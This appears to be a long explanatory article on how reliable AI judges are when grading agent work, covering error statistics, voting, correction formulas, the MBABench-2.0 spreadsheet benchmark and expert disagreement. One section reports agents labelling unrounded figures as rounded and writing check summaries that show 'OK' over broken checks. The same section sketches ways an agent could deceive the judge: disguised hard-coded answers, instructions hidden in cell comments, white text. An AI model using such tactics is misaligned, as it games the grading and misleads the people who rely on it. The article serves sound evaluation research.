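Some evaluators give credit only to work that meets all of its criteria. The argument for this is that somebody still has to repair a financial model with one broken formula. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both this all-or-nothing score and the average share of criteria met, for AI agents on 842 tasks in software, business, writing and other fields. Each task comes from an agent skill, a set of written instructions for a particular workflow. An agentic judge, GPT-5.5 working inside OpenAI's Codex, inspects the finished files and the record of the agent's work. With the skill available, Claude Opus 4.8 met 85.7% of the criteria for finished work on an average task, but met all of them on only 40.9% of tasks.

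Part of such a gap can come from the judge. Suppose a submission satisfies all 20 of its criteria, and the judge wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, independently of the others. The submission's average score is then expected to be 98%, close to the correct 100%. But the chance that all 20 criteria pass is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, so a rule that requires every pass would reject about one perfect submission in three. For a rubric of 416 leaves, the PaperBench average, the chance of passing every leaf would be about one in 4,500.

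False passes do much less harm under this rule. If a submission really fails three criteria and the judge wrongly passes each with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the submission will pass all three only once in a thousand gradings. An all-must-pass rule therefore suits a decision in which accepting bad work is much worse than rejecting good work. However, the errors may not be independent, since a submission that misleads the judge on one criterion may well mislead it on the others too. Correlation among false fails makes perfect work more likely to pass. If false fails on all 20 criteria always occurred together, 98% of perfect submissions would pass.

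Li and colleagues graded Opus 4.8's work on 50 of the tasks twice with the same judge and compared both runs with human verdicts. The two runs differed on only 3.29% of the 941 criteria, but the share of tasks on which the agent had followed every required step was 26% in one run and 20% in the other, compared with 20% according to the human verdicts. On the criteria for finished work, the shares were 52% and 56% in the two runs and 54% according to the human verdicts.

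Changing the judge model had a far larger effect. The team regraded three agents' work on the same 50 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table gives the results for finished work when the agents had the skill available.

| Agent | Average score, GPT-5.5 judge | Average score, Sonnet 5.5 judge | All criteria met, GPT-5.5 judge | All criteria met, Sonnet 5.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 52% | 30% |
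| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 73.4% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 66.2% | 20% | 8% |

For Opus 4.8, the stricter judge lowered the average score by about 4 points and the all-must-pass score by 22 points, leaving the latter far below the human figure of 54%. The three agents kept the same order on all six measures in the study, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the rubrics are robust. Under Sonnet 5.5, however, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by only one task in the last column. An all-must-pass percentage is hard to interpret unless the report names the judge that produced it.

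### What a majority vote changes

An evaluator who can afford it may grade each criterion three times and take the majority verdict. If one run is right with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is 0.896, so taking the majority of three runs raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%, and five runs raise it to 94%. Voting favours the verdict the judge already gives most often, even when that verdict is wrong. If the judge gets a criterion wrong 80% of the time, the majority of three runs gets it wrong about 90% of the time.

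Unlike voting, averaging the scores of three complete gradings reduces the spread but leaves the expected score unchanged. Suppose that the 15 unstable criteria in the earlier example all deserve a pass. A single grading is then 3 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The mean of three gradings is also 3 points too low on average, but its standard deviation is 0.9. Voting cuts the shortfall to about 1.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the same 15 criteria all deserved to fail, a single grading would be 12 points too high on average, and voting would increase this error to more than 13. In the study by Tiwari, scores from the second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, were still 9.5 points too high on average after three gradings of each answer.

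A majority vote over three runs does not require three full gradings. Once two runs agree on a criterion, a third cannot change the majority, so the judge only has to regrade the criteria on which the first two differ. If they differ on 5% of criteria, the total is about 2.05 gradings, provided that the judge grades each criterion separately.

How much could voting have helped in SkillForgeBench? The judge's two runs disagreed with the human verdicts on 3.61% and 3.40% of criteria, about as often as they disagreed with each other (3.29%). It is tempting to conclude that all the remaining error is random. But if every verdict is a pass or a fail, then wherever the three sets of verdicts are not unanimous, one of them stands alone against the other two. The share on which the human stands alone is

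$$\frac{3.61 + 3.40 - 3.29}{2} = 1.86\%,$$

or about 17 criteria. Roughly half of each run's disagreements with the human also occurred in the other run. Further runs would probably repeat most of these, whichever side is right, and voting could remove only the others. The agreement is impressive all the same, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. It rests on 50 tasks by one agent, and the 95% interval for the first run's disagreement with the human extends from 2.2% to 5.4%.

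### Different judges, same mistakes

A panel of models from different companies may be a better safeguard if the models have different weaknesses. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 5,003 verdicts about chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and other short texts, all with human labels. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and one made by Perplexity.

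The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all, and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors were independent, the share would have been about 50.3%, allowing for how often each judge gives that answer on the criterion overall. For Perplexity's model, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. Replacing the three language models with more expensive ones from the same companies barely changed the result for Jev (94.8%).

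Consequently, the median verdict of several judges did not clearly beat the best single judge in any of the study's conditions. Letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to a language model saved money but didn't help accuracy much. With the cheaper language models, this approach was at best 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold knowing the correct answers.

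Some of these "errors" are cases in which the human label is doubtful. Where several people had rated a text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. The raters may also have known conventions that the judges did not. On a set of learners' essays, human raters placed 36.3% of the marks in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models placed more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest unstated conventions, shared training and literal reading as possible causes, but say they cannot separate these with their data. The longest text in these seven sets was 1,114 words, so the exact percentages may not hold for a code repository.

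The gain from a panel depends directly on this correlation. If the errors of $k$ equally accurate judges have correlation $\rho$, the average of their marks is as precise as the average of

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho = 0.5$, three judges are worth 1.5, and no number of them is worth more than two. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right, unless the panel has first shown on expert-marked work that its members make different mistakes.

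### Correcting for known error rates

A systematic error does less harm if its size is known. A judge's sensitivity is another name for its recall, and its specificity is the share of criteria deserving a fail that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's passes consist of correct ones and false ones, and the observed pass rate is

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

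Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 41% of criteria. The corrected rate is $(0.41 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.21/0.70 = 0.30$. If 300 of 1,000 criteria deserve a pass, the judge correctly passes 270 of them and wrongly passes 140 of the other 700, which gives 410 passes, or 41%.

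This judge agrees with the expert on 83% of criteria, matching o3-mini's accuracy in PaperBench's JudgeEval, but it overstates the pass rate by 11 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can overstate or understate a score by up to $1-r$. At 90% agreement, each score can be off by up to 10 points, so a raw comparison is guaranteed to put two models in the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

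The direction of the error depends on the quality of the work. The judge in the example overstates true pass rates below 67% and understates those above it. It also shrinks differences, so true rates of 30% and 40% appear as 41% and 48%. At 67%, the false passes and false fails cancel out. SimpleJudge's errors on JudgeEval seemed to balance in much the same way, but it could still overrate weak submissions and underrate strong ones.

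For strong submissions, the correction can matter as much as the differences between scores on a leaderboard. With invented error rates, for example, a reported score of 93% is corrected to 97% if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, but to 90% if it has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.50. The difference between these corrected scores is larger than the range of the top three PaperBench Code-Dev scores in the Qwen3.8 model card.

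Evaluators usually have to estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample that both the judge and experts have marked, and this adds uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value. Intervals that allowed for both the bias and the calibration error contained it about 95% of the time. These corrected intervals can be wide. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, the intervals for corrected win rates spanned 18 to 27 percentage points.

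The experts who marked the calibration set could instead have marked a random sample of the work and reported its pass rate. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of the same labels, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited amount of work at no cost. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, correcting the judge's pass rate can be more precise than using the experts' labels alone only if both exceed about 85%. At 90% each, it is more precise for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

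The formula applies to a pass rate, so a weighted rubric needs extra care. If a judge is better at checking results than at reading code, as SimpleJudge was, the pass rates for the two types of criterion need separate corrections before they are combined. The formula also corrects only the total. It does not identify which 140 of the 410 passes are false, so it cannot help someone who must decide about a particular criterion.

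### When error rates differ between submissions

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new work as on the calibration set. Suppose those rates were measured on one agent's submissions, where specificity was 0.80, but a second agent makes subtler mistakes and the judge detects only 60% of them. Both agents have a true pass rate of 30%. The judge correctly passes 27% of the second agent's criteria and wrongly passes another 28%, for an observed pass rate of 55%, which the formula adjusts to 50%. The second agent now appears to be 20 points better than the first, although their raw scores differ by only 14 points.

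The correction enlarges the mismatch because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity known as Youden's $J$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose passes are unrelated to quality. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when $J$ is small and differs between the models under test. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

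| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with shared error rates increased its lead and gave an interval that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Correcting with separate rates avoided the false conclusion, but the interval was too wide to be useful. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and the judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between them, yet the correction with shared rates still gave Qwen a lead of about 9 points.

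Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model under test, with confidence intervals, along with the difference in $J$ between models. A large difference rules out shared error rates, which may be unsafe even when the difference is small, as the mathematics result shows. When the figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, present robustness to a change of data as an advantage of the same formula. The two papers are about different kinds of change. The formula works when the new submissions are better or worse than those in the calibration set, as long as the judge detects good and bad work as reliably in the new set as in the calibration set. It fails when that reliability changes. A submission written to deceive the judge changes it, so error rates measured on honest work cannot correct that submission's score.

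### Combining expert and judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids assumptions about error rates by having experts mark a random sample of the same work that the judge is grading. The judge marks everything. The evaluator then calculates how far the judge's average differs from the experts' on the sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's overall average. With expert verdicts $y_j$ and judge verdicts $\hat{y}_j$ on a sample of $m$ criteria,

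$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat y_j - y_j).$$

Suppose the judge passes 41% of several thousand criteria. Experts mark a random sample of 200 and pass 60, while the judge passed 82 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample was 11 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the criteria is 30%. A refined version of this method, PPI++, adds a weight that determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses only the expert sample.

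Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than correcting by sensitivity and specificity. They also show that, without further assumptions, no method is more precise for pass-or-fail verdicts than PPI++ with the best weight. If the judge marks enough work to make its own sampling error negligible, their formulas give the following precision for 200 random expert labels and the judge from the worked example.

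| Method | 95% margin around a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|
| Expert labels only | ±6.4 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±4.8 points |

The simple correction is less precise here than using the expert labels alone. PPI++ does better, matching the precision of about 350 expert labels without the judge.

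PPI++ requires a new expert sample for every system under test. Fiedler shows that reusing labels from one agent's work for another turns PPI++ into the fragile correction with shared error rates. In the biology comparison, PPI++ with separate samples found the right winner, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, outside that interval.

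Dorner and colleagues ask how many expert labels a judge can save by any method of this kind. If the judge has marked an unlimited amount of work, the answer depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the true ones. Each expert label is then worth

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Their main theorem states that when the judge is no more accurate at its task than the model it evaluates, $\tau$ cannot exceed 2. The judge can save at most half of the expert labels, however much work it marks. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chat answers the savings were usually smaller, and exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

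The theorem is most relevant to a judge that has to work out the right answer itself. Such a judge penalises a better model wherever that model is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with pass-or-fail answers ranks a group of models in the exact reverse of their true order if every model gets right everything the judge does, and more.

The limit need not apply when a rubric, a reference answer or the ability to run code gives a judge an advantage over the model that did the work. The judge in SkillForgeBench may be an example. Its kappa of 0.90 implies a correlation of about the same size, because judge and human passed similar numbers of criteria. At that level, one expert label combined with the judge's verdicts would be as informative as about five expert labels alone. This estimate is optimistic because criteria from the same submission are not independent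 and 50 tasks are a small sample. It also applies only to ordinary work by one agent. To rely on a similar reduction in expert labels for another agent, an evaluator has to have experts mark a sample of whole submissions from that agent.

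## MBABench-2.0: grading financial spreadsheets built from scratch

MBABench-2.0 is a benchmark whose pass mark depends on its judge's measured error rate. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) give AI agents 101 tasks, each of which requires a complete financial model in Excel. The agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a list of questions, and must add the model to the workbook and link its answers to the model. Finance experts wrote every task from scratch, along with a reference answer called the golden solution. They estimate that the longest task would take 33 hours for a modeller with at least three years of experience.

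### Why a correct number is not enough

In a task called DayMonthYear, the agent forecasts a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow for each of 3,653 days, values the company and answers 130 questions. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, working in the company's Cowork product, answered all 130 correctly. It still failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its spreadsheet broke when key inputs changed substantially. This matters because managers and clients usually want to try other assumptions.

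A number can also be right by luck. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark, describes an agent that added up a range of quarters that was off by one. The answer still matched because neighbouring quarters had similar values. In another case, an agent pasted results computed elsewhere into a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, leaving no formulas for a reviewer to check. A comparison with an answer key would have accepted both workbooks, but the judge failed both.

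### Fixed rules and judged criteria

The rubric has 129 criteria in 12 categories. 93 apply to every task, and the other 36 apply only if the financial model needs a particular feature, such as several scenarios. The task's author decides which of the 36 apply before grading begins. By contrast, bankers wrote a separate rubric for each of 100 investment-banking tasks in *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), typically with more than 100 criteria. A shared rubric makes new tasks easier to add and lets the researchers test the judge on every criterion.

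Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria. The most important of these criteria, final calculation accuracy, requires every answer to match the golden solution, and a single wrong, missing or typed-in number violates it. The rule ignores differences in display and accepts a cost with the opposite sign, but it does not accept thousands in place of millions. Other fixed rules check for hidden sheets or for columns too narrow to show their contents. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judges the remaining 109 criteria.

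The judge grades criteria for which the right verdict depends on context. Yen and colleagues describe a sheet that converts prices using an exchange rate in cell B1. The formula `=B5*B1` works in its own row, but if someone copies it one row down, Excel changes it to `=B6*B2`, which no longer points to the rate. Writing `$B$1` prevents this. A rule that flagged every reference without dollar signs would also flag harmless formulas that nobody is likely to copy. A judge can in principle tell these cases apart, but the judge in the first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed both planted errors of this type.

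The newer judge receives the agent's workbook, the original input and the golden solution as text, and can read any range of cells on request. It works through all the criteria in one conversation and records a verdict for each, with the location of any mistake. It infers the sheet's appearance from stored settings such as fonts and column widths, because it never sees the sheet as a user would. To decide whether a model would still work with extreme inputs, it reasons from the formulas rather than changing the inputs.

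Some conventions differ between firms, so a judge might penalise an acceptable choice. To prevent this, every agent receives a short document of house standards, written like a firm's internal guidelines. It specifies, for example, that costs are negative and that typed inputs are in blue, which gives the judge a known convention to check. The agents never see the rubric, and the house standards do not cover everything in it. One criterion requires negative numbers in parentheses, which the house standards do not mention, although Poeltl and colleagues list this among the conventions that public codes leave open.

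Giving written conventions to a judge may help less than giving them to the agents. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, gave written conventions to a judge grading 2,464 criteria from BankerToolBench. The conventions made the judge mark criteria as failed 2.2 percentage points more often, with no measurable gain in F1. Many of those criteria already stated the expected value, which left little for the conventions to add.

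### One criterion from definition to verdict

The criterion "Single date driver" requires one clearly labelled date, such as the valuation date, to control all dates and time-dependent calculations in a model. If a deal is postponed, an analyst can then change one cell instead of searching the workbook for every affected formula. The criterion applies only to tasks with a time component. The house standards given to the agent include this rule: "One labelled anchor date drives all date logic."

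In the paper's example, the date is in a cell named `ValDate`, B4 on the assumptions sheet. Formulas on the valuation sheet refer to that cell to calculate the end of each period and the length of the first partial period, and to discount future cash. The judge has to find the date and follow these references across the workbook. A date typed into the middle of a row of formulas would break the chain of references, even if every number were still correct.

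Agents' timelines vary a good deal. In the OnlyOperational task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra linked all the dates in a 14-year timeline to central inputs. In the PastaInc task, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 typed in the first date and copied it across 145 monthly columns.

The rubric classes this criterion as "highly important", the second of four levels. If all seven criteria in its category apply, it is worth 2.94% of the score. A fail also counts as one of the two violations the pass rule allows at this level.

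### Planted errors and expert verdicts

Poeltl and colleagues first tested the judge on planted errors. For each of the 109 judged criteria, they prepared one workbook that clearly satisfied it and another with an unambiguous violation that was not easy to spot. The judge graded each of the 218 workbooks three times. In a second test, experts marked 12 real attempts by four agents of varying ability, and the team compared the experts' marks with the judge's verdicts.

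In the paper, a "positive" result is a violation, so a "false positive" is a satisfied criterion that the judge flags as violated (a false fail), and a "false negative" is a violation that the judge misses (a false pass).

| Measure | Planted-error test | Expert-marked attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| False fails, as a share of satisfied criteria | 0.31% | 1.82% |
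| False passes, as a share of violated criteria | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| F1 for violations | 98.1% | 90.4% |

In the planted-error test, accuracy was at least 93% in every category. The judge made 12 errors, 11 of them false passes. It graded ten workbooks wrongly once and one workbook wrongly twice, so a majority vote would have been right on 217 of the 218 workbooks. However, the team had adjusted the judge after early runs of this test, and the judge considered only one criterion at a time.

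On 12 real attempts, the judge agreed with experts on about 96% of the criteria but missed one in nine violations. The published rates imply 24 false passes and 17 false fails. Experts passed roughly 81% of the criteria, so some agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.88. This indicates strong agreement, although 12 attempts are a small sample.

Poeltl and colleagues do not report how often two experts agreed on the same workbook. In the study by Dücker and colleagues, two investment bankers agreed on 92.1% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. The two studies used different tasks and criteria, so this comparison does not show that the MBABench-2.0 judge is more reliable than a second expert. The experts who checked the judge were on the team that developed the benchmark, so they probably shared an understanding of the criteria that an outsider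 would lack.

A judge that is accurate overall can also be weak in some areas. The judge that Dücker and colleagues built misjudged 4.8% of criteria about whether a given figure had been copied correctly, but 16.1% of those about visual style and 15.4% of those that required tracing a value between sheets or files. The visual style result is relevant to MBABench-2.0, which has 36 formatting criteria, more than in any other category.

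### Grading again, with the same judge and another one

To measure run-to-run variation, Poeltl and colleagues had the judge grade 90 attempts three times each. The judge gave the same verdict all three times on 90.0% of criteria, and the standard deviation of an attempt's score was 3.0 points out of 100. The standard deviation would have been less than 2 points if the criteria had equal weights and the verdicts were independent. The difference probably comes from a few heavily weighted criteria and from verdicts that change together. Over 101 tasks, noise of this size adds only about 0.3 points of uncertainty to an agent's average.

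If each run were independently right 96.4% of the time, all three would agree on 89.7% of criteria, almost exactly the observed figure. This suggests that most of the judge's errors are random, unlike those in SkillForgeBench, where about half recurred in a second run. This inference is uncertain because the accuracy and agreement figures come from different sets of attempts.

Pairs of runs disagreed in 1.5% of cases about whether an attempt passed, which corresponds to two of the 90 attempts. The rate is low partly because most attempts fail however often the judge grades them. The best agent on the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passes only 16% of tasks, so two changed verdicts could be a sizeable share of the passes.

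The team also regraded all 303 attempts by three agents with Fable 5.1 as the judge. Its scores correlated with Sol's at 0.90, and the agents ranked in the same order on both score and pass rate. Fable was stricter, giving scores 1.91 points lower on average. In 60% of the judges' disagreements, Fable flagged a violation and Sol did not. Experts had also noticed when choosing a judge that stronger models flagged more violations.

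Some of this strictness is probably justified, since Sol misses more violations than it wrongly reports. But correcting all of Sol's errors on the expert-marked attempts would have lowered the pass rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. Fable may therefore be adding false fails, and nobody can tell how many without expert marks for its verdicts.

The comparison between models is better evidence of whether Fable favours its own work. Fable 5.1, running in software built by the researchers, scored 11.28 points below GPT-6 Astra when Sol was the judge and 11.58 points below it when Fable was the judge. Favouritism should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened by 0.30 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

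### A pass rule that allows for judging errors

The weighted score can be misleadingly high because many criteria concern structure and format. An agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50%. Poeltl and colleagues therefore rank agents by pass rate. They could not require every criterion to pass, because with a false-fail rate of 1.82%, a perfect workbook would receive 109 correct verdicts only $0.9818^{109}$, or 13.5%, of the time.

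Their rule requires final calculation accuracy and allows a few violations at each level of importance. They chose the limits by weighing how much the criteria matter in practice and by checking that a perfect workbook would usually pass. If $n_i$ is the number of judged criteria at level $i$, $k_i$ the number of violations allowed and $f$ the false-fail rate, the chance that a perfect workbook passes is

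$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=0}^{k_i}\binom{n_i}{j}f^j(1-f)^{n_i-j}=0.946.$$

| Importance | Judged criteria | Violations allowed | Chance that a perfect workbook stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 98.4% |
| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 97.4% |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 99.7% |

The team calculated the 94.6% figure and did not test it on a flawless workbook. The golden solutions lack some of the required documentation and formatting, and there is no human pass rate for comparison. The calculation also assumes independent errors and depends on only 17 false fails. A 95% interval for the false-fail rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, which would put the chance of passing between 98% and 83%.

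The drawback of the allowance is that flawed workbooks can pass. Under the same assumptions, with a false-pass rate of 11.1% and correct final answers, their chances of passing are as follows.

| Real violations in the workbook | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One ultra important | 82% |
| Two ultra important | 17% |
| The full allowance at every level, eight in total | 24% |

A workbook with one serious fault, such as a tax rate typed into a formula, would thus usually pass. Poeltl and colleagues accept this and describe the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks. That is reasonable if "acceptable" means free of violations, but it may not hold if it means within the rule's limits, because a workbook that already has as many violations as the rule allows would fail if the judge wrongly found one more.

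A majority vote over three gradings might work better. If the judge's errors are random, voting would reduce the false-fail rate to about 0.1%, and a perfect workbook would pass about 90% of the time with no allowance. Grading would cost up to three times as much.

### Misleading workbooks

For the validation, people planted hard-to-spot errors in some workbooks, but they did not add false explanations or try to influence the judge's verdict.

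Ordinary attempts already contain misleading statements. Agents often label figures as "rounded to $0.01" when the formulas do not round. In dozens of workbooks, a summary cell can show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it are broken. For example, Grok 4.6 wrote a formula that counts cells containing the word "FAIL" and so ignores a check that returns an error. Poeltl and colleagues identified these problems but do not report how often the judge misses them.

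A dishonest agent could also type its answers into a calculation sheet and link the answer cells to them, so that the answers look like the result of a formula. It could put instructions for the judge in a cell comment. One criterion forbids white text on a white background, but it is in the third level of importance, where the pass rule allows three violations. The agents in the study did not see the rubric, but the rubric and the golden solutions are now public, and developers could train later models on both.

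Recalculating the workbook would make some of these tricks harder. The judge that Dücker and colleagues built can run code on a copy of the agent's files. A judge with that ability could move the valuation date by a year, recalculate and see which other dates change, without relying on the labels and comments.

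## Law, medicine, office work and research reports: when experts disagree

The experts who checked the MBABench-2.0 judge had worked on the benchmark and knew its house standards. Two lawyers reading the same advice to a client have no such shared standards. If one thinks the advice covers the main risk and the other does not, a model judging the advice cannot fully agree with both.

### A judge level with lawyers and financial experts

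*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model judges with experts, and experts with each other, in law and finance. A group of 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks, drawing on their own work and on what clients ask them. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

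To choose a judge, the team had two experts and three models grade GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The figures for each model are its average agreement with the two experts.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| One expert against the other | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Akyürek and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were comparable to the experts, and they chose o4-mini because it cost less. GPT-4.1's kappa was 0.016 higher, but an average rubric has about 18 criteria, so each grader gave roughly 3,500 verdicts, and with that many verdicts sampling error alone could produce the difference.

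The experts' macro F1 and kappa are also hard to reconcile. If macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails, kappa can't be lower than twice the macro F1, minus 1. The three judges' figures are consistent with this, but the experts' F1 of 0.813 would require a kappa of at least 0.626, which would put them slightly ahead of every judge. Either Akyürek and colleagues calculated the two expert figures differently or one figure is wrong. The safest reading is that the two better judges and the experts were about level.

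A judge that matches the experts is still well short of perfect. Suppose that half of all criteria deserve a pass and that each expert is independently right on slightly more than 88% of them. The experts then agree with each other on about 79%, which gives a kappa of 0.59, as in PRBench. A judge that was always right would agree with each expert on about 88%, for a kappa of 0.77. On these assumptions, a judge with a kappa of 0.605 makes about as many errors as an expert.

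### Equal agreement, different errors

Two graders who agree equally often with a third may still make different mistakes. Suppose two experts agree on 80 of 100 criteria, and a judge agrees with each of them on 80. Then all three agree on 70 criteria, and each grader disagrees with the other two on 10, so the judge contradicts the experts on 10 criteria where they agree with each other.

Readers cannot tell from the agreement figures which ten. One expert's lone verdicts might all be close calls about whether an explanation is clear enough, while the judge's might all concern whether a cited case is still good law. A law firm could tolerate differences over clarity but not bad citations. An evaluator who wants to find such a pattern has to separate the criteria on which the experts agree, then sort the judge's errors by subject and weight. PRBench's pooled figures combine law with finance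 and essential criteria with optional ones, so they cannot show this pattern.

Agreement among experts also differs between fields. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, compared its judge's verdicts with those of physicians. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the macro F1 as 0.709, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 if the judge and the physicians passed similar shares of criteria. Akyürek and colleagues note that both the judges and the experts in PRBench reached higher agreement than HealthBench had reported. Part of the difference between the judges' scores therefore probably comes from criteria on which physicians themselves disagree, so the lower score does not show that HealthBench's judge was worse.

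### Choosing between two pieces of office work

Experts also disagree when they compare whole pieces of work. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, collects tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and mechanical engineering. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the results can be slide decks, design files or audio. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. Each comparison takes them over an hour.

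The team also trained a version of GPT-5 to predict these choices. This automated grader receives the request, the reference files, both pieces of work and a rubric. To measure its agreement with the experts, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each choice a score $s$, which is 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders on a comparison is

$$A = 1 - |s_1 - s_2|,$$

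so opposite choices count as 0, and a tie set against a definite choice counts as 0.5. The automated grader's average agreement with an expert was 65.7%, and that between two experts was 70.8%.

Graders who chose at random and never called a tie would already reach 50%, so a gap of five points is larger than it looks. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable here because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores. With penalties proportional to distance, it would simply correct $A$ for chance. If chance agreement were 50%, the weighted kappa would be about 0.31 for the automated grader and 0.42 for the experts. On that scale the grader is further behind the experts, who themselves agree only moderately.

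As on MT-Bench, agreement was higher when one side was clearly better. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader agreed most with experts, and experts with each other, on the work of less capable models. The grader is therefore least reliable when the model's work and the human's are close in quality. They were already close for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, whose work the experts rated as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

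The automated grader also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which the team links to evidence that models favour their own answers. An outside run is consistent with this. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, the documentation for a reimplementation of the benchmark, reports that GPT-5 scored 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points, when OpenAI's automated grader marked each submission three times. On OpenAI's leaderboard, GPT-5 won or tied 34.6% of comparisons. A GPT-5 judge that favoured GPT-5's work would produce a gap in this direction, but the two runs used different tools and produced different work, so the grader may not account for the whole gap.

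Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures. Some require internet access, which the grader lacks, and three software tasks require programming languages other than Python. The grader also handles non-speech audio poorly, and missing fonts can change how documents are rendered. These problems come from the grader's tools, so a better model with the same tools would still have them.

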